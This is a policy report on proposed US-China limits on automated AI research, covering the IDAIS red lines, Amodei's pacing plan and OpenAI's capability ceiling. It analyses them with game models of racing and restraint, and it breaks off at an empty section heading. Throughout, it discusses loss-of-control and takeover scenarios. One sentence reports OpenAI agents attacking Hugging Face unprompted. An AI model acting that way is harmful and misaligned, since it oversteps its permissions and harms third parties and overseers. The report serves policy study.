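# First-mover incentives and international limits on automated AI research

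## The limits proposed on automated AI research

In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test new AI systems with little or no human involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, already give a good share of this work to their own models. Since 2024, scientists, AI company employees and the chief executives of both firms have proposed limits on it, ranging from a speed cap to a ban. Most of them think a limit would eventually have to cover both the United States and China. Opinions differ on whether two rival states would ever agree to one. Some think this is the hardest AI limit to agree on, because the first state to automate may gain a permanent lead. Others think it is the easiest, because that state may also be the first to lose control of its AI.

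### How AI could speed up its own development

Most of the work behind a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) is fairly ordinary. Researchers think of a change to the design or the training data, write the code and test it on a small model. Most ideas fail, and the ones that work go into a large training run, which can take weeks or months. Testers then look for faults in the finished model. An AI system that writes code and runs experiments can take over these jobs one at a time. As long as people still choose the ideas and check the results, their working hours limit the speed of the whole process.

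Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. If people alone need twelve months to build a generation of models, and each generation doubles the speed of research on the next, then the second generation takes six months, the third takes three months, and the fourth takes six weeks. All the generations after the first fit within a single year. In practice the doublings might taper off, because faster research does not by itself speed up chips or training runs. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a forecast that innovation would speed up "from months to literally seconds". That is hard to believe of any process that includes a training run.

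People use "recursive self-improvement" in a looser and a stricter sense, which explains some apparent contradictions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and in that sense he wrote in September 2026 that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. In November he said that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but may soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

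AI is already speeding up AI research, with people still involved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, a finding The Straits Times also reported. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic considers itself past its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind credits self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Some researchers suspect that such claims are marketing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, on the companies' "hype train", and notes that Anthropic gave its warning days after filing to go public. The companies do have a commercial motive, but METR's finding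 is harder to attribute to marketing.

### Why it might matter who goes first

The leader is the state ahead in AI research, which at the end of 2026 is the United States, and the follower is the state behind it, China. The first-mover advantage is the gain a state gets from automating AI research before its rival. With most technologies this gain fades as the follower copies the leader. With automated research it might not, because the leader gets faster at research itself. In the example above, a follower that starts automating six months later than the leader is one generation behind at first and ends up many generations behind. The example assumes that the doublings continue and that the follower cannot steal the leader's models. At the extreme, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

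Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead in AI and one in which the Chinese Communist Party competes near the frontier. The company warned that democracies might not have long to lock in a lead, and asked for tighter controls on the computing power that reaches Chinese labs.

The other reason to care about the order is loss of control, which means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways the developers cannot stop. Amodei worries that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand these systems, and he points to an incident in summer 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. If automated research makes loss of control likely, the state that goes first also faces that risk first and may not benefit from its lead.

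Game theorists have two simple models for a choice like this, in which each state either shows restraint or defects by automating anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the label to the companies, each of which would lose out by slowing down alone. In a stag hunt, each side does best by showing restraint if it expects the other to do the same. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Mistrust is therefore the main obstacle to restraint in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma even a state that completely trusts its rival would still want to defect.

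Breakout is leaving or cheating on an agreement to gain a lead before others can respond. Verification is checking that the other parties keep to the agreement. A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it once power has shifted. For instance, a state might sincerely intend to share the benefits of automated research with its rival, but the rival might still refuse the offer because nothing would make the first state keep its promise after it had won.

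### What each proposal would restrict

The oldest of the main proposals is a red line, something no party may do. It comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second meeting in Beijing in March 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signers of the resulting statement. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

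IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* sets out five red lines. Four concern power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The other rules out AI systems copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to a model that builds its own successor. Because the rule requires both approval and assistance, a company crosses the line if it approves a fully automated research programme and then leaves it alone. A company whose models do 95% of the research while a few employees help probably does not. How much assistance is enough was not a practical question in 2024, but it had become one by 2026.

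On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed without stopping it. The Next Web reported 1,134 signers at launch, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

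The letter would not restrict anything yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also says this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, writing that the signers want mechanisms ready for later and are not calling for a change of pace now. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the mechanism would be a global slowdown that outsiders could verify. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, which seems fair. The vagueness probably helped to collect signatures, since people who want a slowdown next year could sign alongside people who only want the option.

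Amodei went further in September. His essay contains a three-step plan:

1. Every frontier company takes in outside evaluators and gives them the access an employee would have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, much as some banking supervisors work inside the banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
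3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously.

The evaluators matter most for any later agreement, because without them outsiders would have to take a company's word that it was pacing its work. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) could now greatly reduce the risk.

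*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it in research on more capable models. The Straits Times reported that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, with the possibility of more later. Separately, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

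If every new model has to wait 14 days before it can work on its successor, the cycle can repeat at most 26 times a year. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it can repeat about four to six times. A 14-day wait would therefore barely slow down a company that brings out a new generation every few months, and would matter only if the cycle became much faster. The longer wait would start to slow companies down sooner. But a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei wrote in a passage that Constantin quotes. That is presumably why Amodei wants Congress to impose the wait on everybody.

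Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Altman said in a statement that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). To pass each threshold, a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards.

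Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold lies, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

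Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point as things stand. A ceiling that rises whenever a company shows that its safeguards are good enough could be a real limit, but only if someone other than the company judges the safeguards. Landymore objects that Altman runs one of the companies he is worried about and could act himself. OpenAI responds that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules.

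### How the proposals differ

These proposals restrict different things, though their backers often sound alike. The Beijing red line would let a model become as capable as anyone liked, as long as people approved the work and took part in it. OpenAI's ceiling would let a company automate its research completely, as long as the resulting model stayed below the threshold and people could still monitor it. Amodei's waiting period would in principle allow both unlimited capability and full automation, but more slowly. None of the three would stop AI development, unlike a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, which would hold off superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

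| Proposal | Kind of limit | Whom it would cover | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | Ban on self-improvement without human approval and assistance | All developers, in every country | A call by 24 experts |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None yet, only tools for a later slowdown | All frontier developers, through an international effort | A request to the US government |
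| Amodei, September 2026 | Outside evaluators, then limits on the rate of progress | Companies first, then democracies, then authoritarian states if possible | Anthropic has adopted the first step |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Speed cap in the form of a waiting period | Companies under US federal law | An outline for Congress, with a 14-day version in force at Anthropic |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Ceiling on capability that can rise over time | Every frontier company | A proposal without a first threshold |

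None of the limits in the table binds a state. The only restrictions already in force are those Anthropic has placed on itself, and Anthropic can lift them. A national law would be firmer, but it would leave Chinese developers free to continue, which is the usual objection in Washington.

Amodei's reply to the objection is unusual because it combines coordination with China and continued export controls against it. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that in September he asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In November he again called for coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises and agrees with his reasoning that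 the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

This is coherent as American policy, because the controls slow down the follower and so give the leader room to slow down too. But China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. Stan also cites Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, who objected that Amodei admits the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The objection is fair. Amodei presents keeping the American lead as an advantage of coordinated pacing, and a follower has little reason to sign such an agreement unless it fears the technology more than it fears staying behind. The United States could in principle trade the controls for Chinese restraint, but Amodei wants to keep them.

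### The hardest limit to agree, or the easiest

The argument that limits on automated AI research would be the hardest to establish starts with the rewards of cheating. If a state breaks an ordinary arms agreement by building a hundred extra missiles, its rival can roughly restore the balance by building a hundred of its own once it finds out. A state that secretly automates AI research might get faster at it every month, and a rival that finds out after a year may have no way of catching up. The reward for cheating is therefore unusually large and the threat of retaliation unusually weak. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because the software would run in data centres that would be operating anyway. The two states also want different things from a deal, since the leader wants to keep its lead and the follower wants to avoid making that lead permanent.

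The Council on Foreign Relations comes close to this position in an article explaining why the AI race cannot slow down. It describes Anthropic's idea of a slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control, and cites Anthropic's admission that well-resourced labs in several countries would all have to agree. The Council is therefore arguing that the limit is very hard, which is a little weaker than saying that no other AI limit is harder. The stronger claim also needs the premise that a lead in automated research helps the leader extend it.

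The argument that limits on automated AI research would be the easiest to agree on rests on the danger to the state that breaks them. A state that secretly automates AI research may end up with a system it cannot control, in which case it gains nothing by cheating, whereas a state that secretly builds missiles at least has the missiles. Most other limits on AI lack this feature. A ban on AI cyberweapons, for example, would require each government to give up something that works and that it wants. With automated AI research, each government has its own reasons to fear what it would be giving up. Because its own restraint would not protect it from a rival's accident, it would also want the rival in the agreement, and it would have good reason to let the rival verify its compliance.

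The signers of the IDAIS Beijing statement recall that scientists and governments coordinated to avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and they propose red lines as a way to do so again. This precedent shows at most that rivals can agree when they share a fear, and the signers did not claim that self-improvement would be the easiest of their five red lines to settle. Much of the fear about AI comes from inside the companies. Pachocki wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

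Amodei wants to slow down because AI systems might escape human control, but he rejects a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that mainly fears losing control will think it is in a stag hunt, while one that mainly fears coming second will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Washington and Beijing could look at the same evidence and disagree about which game they are playing.

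## Game models of two states deciding whether to accept a limit

Which game two states are playing depends on what they would gain by winning, what they would lose by coming second, and how dangerous automated research would be. The small model below makes this exact. It was made for this report to illustrate the point, uses invented numbers, and is simpler than the published models that follow it.

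### A model of the choice

Two states each decide, once and at the same time, whether to hold back or to automate AI research. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one automates alone and keeps control of its systems, it wins, gets W and dominates the other state, which gets −L. If either state loses control, both get −C. The probability of losing control is q1 if one state automates and q2 if both do. If both automate and keep control, each is equally likely to win.

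Take a state whose rival is holding back. If it automates, it wins W with probability 1 − q1 and suffers C with probability q1. Holding back would have paid 0, so automating alone beats mutual restraint when

(1 − q1)W > q1C.

In other words, q1 has to be below W/(W + C). The loss from being dominated, L, is not in this condition because a state that is sure its rival will keep an agreement has no rival programme to fear. It would break the agreement only to win.

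Now take a state whose rival is automating. If it holds back, its average payoff is −(1 − q1)L − q1C, because the rival either keeps control and dominates it or loses control and ruins both. If it automates too, its average payoff is (1 − q2)(W − L)/2 − q2C. Holding back is better when

(q2 − q1)C > (1 − q2)(W − L)/2 + (1 − q1)L.

The left-hand side is the danger that a second programme adds, and the right-hand side is what the state gives up by leaving the race to its rival.

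Let W and L both be 10 and C be 100, so that losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good. A state then gains by automating alone as long as q1 is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If its rival is automating, the state does better by holding back only if a second programme would add at least 9.5 percentage points of risk when q1 is 5%, or at least 8 points when q1 is 20%.

### Four games from the same payoffs

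With these values, fairly small changes in the two probabilities produce four different games. The table gives the average payoff to a state in each situation.

| q1 and q2 | Both hold back | It automates alone | It holds back alone | Both automate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% and 25% | 0 | −12 | −28 | −25 | Stag hunt |
| 5% and 20% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −20 | Chicken |
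| 20% and 35% | 0 | −12 | −28 | −35 | Restraint is always best |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state's payoff would be 10 higher if both held back than if both automated. But each state raises its own payoff by 4.5 by automating, whether or not the other does. A limit could hold only if something outside the game, such as a penalty for cheating, changed these payoffs.

In the stag hunt, a state that automates while its rival holds back gets a payoff 12 lower than if it had also held back. A state that holds back while its rival automates gets 3 less than if it had also automated. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 12p is greater than 3(1 − p), which means p is above 20%. Two states could therefore distrust each other quite a lot and still keep an agreement to hold back.

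Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each state most wants to automate while the other holds back, but if the other automates, it would rather hold back than have both automate. Trust does harm in this game because a state that expects its rival to hold back has a reason to automate. With the payoffs in the table, a state should automate if it thinks its rival is more than 55% likely to hold back. If one state visibly commits to automating first, the other does best to hold back, so each has a reason to hurry.

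When the probabilities are 20% and 35%, each state holds back regardless of what the other does. A treaty would be almost unnecessary, though each state would still want the other to sign, because a rival's programme would lower the state's own payoff by 28 on average.

The loss from being dominated matters more than it appears to in the table. Suppose that L is 50 instead of 10, because the government expects a victorious rival to overthrow it. With probabilities of 20% and 25%, the game is still a stag hunt, and a state that breaks a working agreement is still 12 worse off. But a state that holds back while its rival automates is now 20 worse off than if it had joined in, and the trust it needs in order to hold back rises from 20% to 62.5%. Fear of domination therefore makes states much less willing to rely on an agreement, though it doesn't tempt them to break one that the other side is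 certain to keep.

### When the two states disagree about the danger

So far both states have believed the same probabilities. Suppose instead that one is frightened and puts the probabilities of catastrophe at 20% and 25%, while the other is confident and puts them at 5% and 10%. The confident state thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it automates. The frightened state anticipates this, and its best reply is to automate too, because it expects −25 from a race and −28 from standing aside. Both states therefore race, even though one of them thinks the race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe.

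Making the frightened state more afraid would not help. If it put the probabilities at 20% and 35%, it would hold back, and the confident state would automate alone. The confident state would still automate if the frightened state put q1 at 90%. The confident state's estimate of q1 has to rise, and an increase from 5% to 10% is enough to remove its incentive to automate alone, since doing so would then yield 9 − 10 = −1. Mutual restraint can last only if the lower of the two states' estimates of q1 is above W/(W + C).

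Even then, the agreement would be fragile at first. A state that puts the probabilities at 10% and 15% loses only 1 by automating when its rival holds back, but loses 4 by holding back when its rival automates. To hold back, it would need to be at least 80% sure that its rival will too. If it puts the probabilities at 20% and 25%, it needs to be only 20% sure. Shared fear therefore makes an agreement possible, and the agreement becomes more stable as that fear grows.

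This gives a frightened government a reason to show its rival the evidence that frightened it. A company or state that hides its accidents to avoid embarrassment may leave the other side too confident to accept a limit. But evidence can't settle every disagreement, because governments may also value victory differently. A government that values victory at 50 instead of 10 will automate alone at any q1 below one in three, so two governments could agree that the risk is 20% and still have different incentives.

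The states may also misread each other. Two frightened states will race if each thinks the other is more than 80% likely to be confident. A state can't solve this by saying it is frightened, because a state that planned to automate would say the same thing, hoping its rival would hold back.

Disagreement about who would win also makes a limit harder to accept. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. They warn that rivals could reach different conclusions about the balance of power and that both might expect to win a war. The same could happen in a research race. If each state in the stag hunt believed it had an 80% chance of winning a race in which both kept control, the trust it needed would rise from 20% to 38%.

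### How racing creates the danger

The model takes q1 and q2 as given, but a race might itself produce the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this could happen. In its model, each team has some capability and chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner avoids a disaster with a probability equal to its precautions, so precautions of 0.7 leave a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

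A team cuts its precautions as long as the better chance of winning outweighs the added risk for it. Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, and that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. Every team then chooses precautions of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full precautions), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, the chance of a disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero. Adding teams increases the risk. At full enmity and a μ of 2, two teams take full precautions, while five teams face a 60% chance of disaster.

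The two teams that were perfectly safe, with full enmity and a μ of 2, become less safe when they have information about capability. Under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of a disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone's capability is public. Public information is more dangerous here because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to give up precautions to stay ahead. At full enmity its precautions equal its lead, so a team that is ahead by 0.1 takes precautions of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. When enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information. With an enmity of one half and a μ of 1, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private information, although it is lowest when the teams know nothing about capability.

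The model is about knowing how capable a rival is, so it doesn't show that inspections are dangerous. Inspectors would mainly check whether the rival is holding back, which is what states in a stag hunt need to know. In practice, though, the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. If inspectors found that the follower was only weeks behind and the agreement then collapsed, their finding would make the resulting race worse.

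*Racing to the Precipice* also gives players no option to stay out of the race and treats a disaster as no worse than victory by a hated rival. It therefore shows what an agreement might prevent but reveals little about whether states would sign one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) added time and the choice to wait. Two players learn about a technology over many rounds, moving through three levels of knowledge. In every round, each player can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe. Unlike in the older model, a disaster is always worse than losing. The researchers looked for the least dangerous stable way of playing, so their results describe the best case.

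They found that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and a player who deploys the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster with some fixed probability. When that probability is above about 20%, neither the leader nor the laggard deploys anything while one is still behind the other. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at once. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both players to stop waiting and take the largest risk available. Further improvements reduce the danger, because the players are already taking all the risk they can. High enmity makes this backfiring less likely, because the players would have been reckless anyway.

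The same thing happens in the two-state model when research on control lowers q1 from 20% to 5%, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Partial progress on safety could undermine a limit that the states were keeping out of fear. This is a weak argument against safety research, since a q1 close to zero would be better than any treaty, but the years before q1 falls that far could be difficult.

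The other main result of Stafford and colleagues is that a state that is behind is most dangerous when it dreads losing and is close enough to win by neglecting safety but too far behind to win otherwise. A laggard with almost no chance gives up, while one that has caught up can be careful because it may win safely. The dangerous laggard may also make the leader more reckless, since a leader that expects its rival to cause a disaster has a reason to finish first. This effect on the leader disappears if accidents harm only the state that causes them.

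By this logic, American export controls could make a race safer if they hold China far behind, but more dangerous if they leave China just close enough to win by taking less care. Nobody knows what size of gap separates the two cases. The researchers warn against using their model to adjust the gap and think that reducing enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of gap.

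### When holding back is in a state's own interest

Several models from 2025 and 2026 directly address whether states would agree to slow down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline speed and an accelerated one. In the model, one of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most mental work. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to build it first. If either country accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' payoffs.

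Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, and that first place is worth 10 more than second. Accelerating alone is then worth 3. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from acceleration is less than 3, and in a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, if it is more than 3.

Abraham and colleagues regard the game of chicken as unrealistic, but that follows from their assumption that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the two-state model, this means setting q1 equal to q2. A second programme then adds no danger, so joining a race that the rival has already started is always better than standing aside. They acknowledge that a higher cost when both countries accelerate would change the game. The cost probably would be higher if Armstrong and colleagues are right that competition weakens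 precautions.

They also studied a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the first-mover gain exceeds the shared cost by 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, countries that stick to their choices will hold back as long as the baseline speed earns them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the baseline speed has to earn them at least 1 more. Agreement therefore gets harder as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in each round. It looks harder still with automated research, because a company that automates probably earns more in the meantime than one that doesn't.

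*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, derives a stag hunt using almost the same payoffs as the two-state model. Like RAND's model, it uses a single level of risk. The game becomes a stag hunt at the same threshold, a risk of W/(W + C), where W is the value of winning and C is the harm from losing control. Restraint becomes stable at a 10% risk if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

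The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash wrote that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building an AI that may take over is equivalent to firing one. In Ash's view, a rival that builds such an AI in secret and keeps control of it wins, and nobody can retaliate.

Ash and the post partly address different questions. Ash is right that a state which holds back has no protection if its rival automates successfully, and in a model with a single level of risk, it always regrets holding back in that case. The post is right that this doesn't make a state want to break an agreement its rival is keeping. The 50% figure would be correct only if losing control were no worse than winning is good. A reader of the post suggested that leaders might see it almost that way because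 they may expect superintelligence to cure ageing, so building it quickly could give them enormously long lives. But a government that cares mainly about its country's survival would put C much higher than W.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allowed the two states to differ in strength. Each either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work safe, which slows it down. They took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. Someone still wins if both states pause, so the pause is a slower and safer race. They found four possible "worlds":

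- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Their formulas show how much harder an agreement becomes when one state is ahead. If the winner takes everything and the stronger state is very likely to win, a mutual pause between two equal states is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Under the same assumptions, a state whose lead is slightly larger than the handicap of pausing will pause if the laggard does, regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be. The laggard will join it only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. When this ratio is between about 1.35 and 3.6, the two states are in Subversion.

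The follower is harder to persuade in this model because a responsible frontrunner gives it a chance to take the lead. This fits badly with the American worry that China's form of government alone would make it cheat on a limit the United States accepted. If China were ahead, the United States would face the same temptation in the model. Uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. When Roussel and colleagues doubled it, the level at which two equal states can sustain a pause fell from about 1.6 to 0.8. In *Racing to the Precipice*, states similarly take fewer risks when they can't tell who is likely to win.

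Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both assume that the two states hold the same beliefs about the danger, and both leave differing beliefs to later work. This omission is serious because one confident state is enough to prevent a limit. Giving the states only two choices also leaves out sabotage. Root (2026), also at RAND, included sabotage in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and found that the United States and China would each sabotage the other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike made the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added risks that build up over time and threaten both countries.

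### Whether a race defeats itself

The models so far treat the size of the prize and the size of the danger as separate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the two are linked. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational, care above all about their survival, and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they make racing a mistake.

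The first of the three dangers they describe is war. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories before that happens. The racing state could avoid this only if its rival didn't understand the technology, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The second is unlikely for such a large project. The third means a close race with no time to spare for safety.

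Loss of control is the danger that bears most directly on automated research. A system that could overwhelm every army would also be an existential threat to its owner if it escaped control, so a large prize implies a large C. A large prize also implies a higher probability of losing control. A decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement, for example from AI systems automating AI research, because slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Very fast improvement would also leave people the least time to work out how to control the result. Even a controlled superintelligence would give whoever ran it enormous power at home, which could end the democracy that the American project was supposed to defend.

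The states are in a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, if these dangers are as large as they believe. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone is evidently meant to get 2 and the other 0, although the printed table fits this only if the column player's payoff comes first. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

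The same paper gives a much less encouraging example, in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. It regards Chinese domination as no better than a loss of control. A government that cares about national survival will build, because the 10% risk from building is lower than the 20% risk from holding back. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. An agreement can therefore require 11% or 90% confidence that the other state will hold back, depending on how bad domination is and how much risk the builder thinks it is taking.

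The example also contains the best objection to the argument. It sets the American risk of losing control at 10% but counts China's success and China's failure as equally disastrous. A state that believes it alone can keep control, because its engineers are better or its government more careful, can accept both assumptions and race without contradicting itself. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they have no direct answer to a government that says its own risk is 2%.

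The two-state model shows how much this belief matters. Suppose each state thinks it has a 5% chance of losing control if it automates alone, and that its rival would have a 50% chance of doing so. In a race, both chances rise by 5 percentage points, and the outcome depends on whose system comes first. Each state still values automating alone at 4.5. Leaving the race to a careless rival is worth −55, and joining it is worth about −30, because the state then has an even chance of getting there first with a system it trusts. Joining is therefore better than staying out by almost 25, compared with only 4.5 when the rival was equally careful.

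Fear of losing control therefore doesn't always make a state more willing to accept a limit. A state that fears everybody's AI, including its own, has a reason to stop, but one that fears only its rival's has a stronger reason to hurry, and the more alarmed it is, the faster it will want to go. Both states would be much better off under mutual restraint than in a race, but each would want to break the agreement. Their position resembles that of an AI company that thinks the technology is extremely dangerous and wants to build it first.

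In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) concede that racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race. But they consider such certainty implausible and say that a state can influence its rival through cooperation or deterrence. They are right that racing by one side encourages the other to race, but they concede too little, because a state can have good reason to race without being certain that its rival will. In the stag hunt with the original payoffs, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to. If the loss from being dominated is 50, the threshold falls to 38%.

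A better reply is that the risk of war remains even if a state can control the technology. A state that convinced everyone it could control superintelligence would give its rival more reason to attack, since the rival could no longer hope that the project would fail. In the two-state model, automating alone is worth 4.5 to a confident state, and a one in ten chance of losing 50 in an attack would cancel that gain. The danger to democracy is a weaker deterrent. It should worry American voters, but the people who would control the system might welcome it, and a government that already holds unchecked power has no democracy to lose.

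So the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* still has some force against a state that trusts only itself, because a rival might attack its project. That threat deters the state only if the rival would notice the project in time. Katzke and Futerman think it would, because they imagine a huge and distinctive effort to build superintelligence. Automated AI research would be much harder to spot, since it could run in ordinary data centres.

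## Why an agreement both sides want may still fail, and terms meant to save it

Two governments can both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still fail to agree on it. A limit on automated AI research would have to last for years, while the balance of power between the two states changed. Each government therefore has to consider what its rival will do once the rival is stronger. A model in which each government chooses only once leaves this out.

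### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

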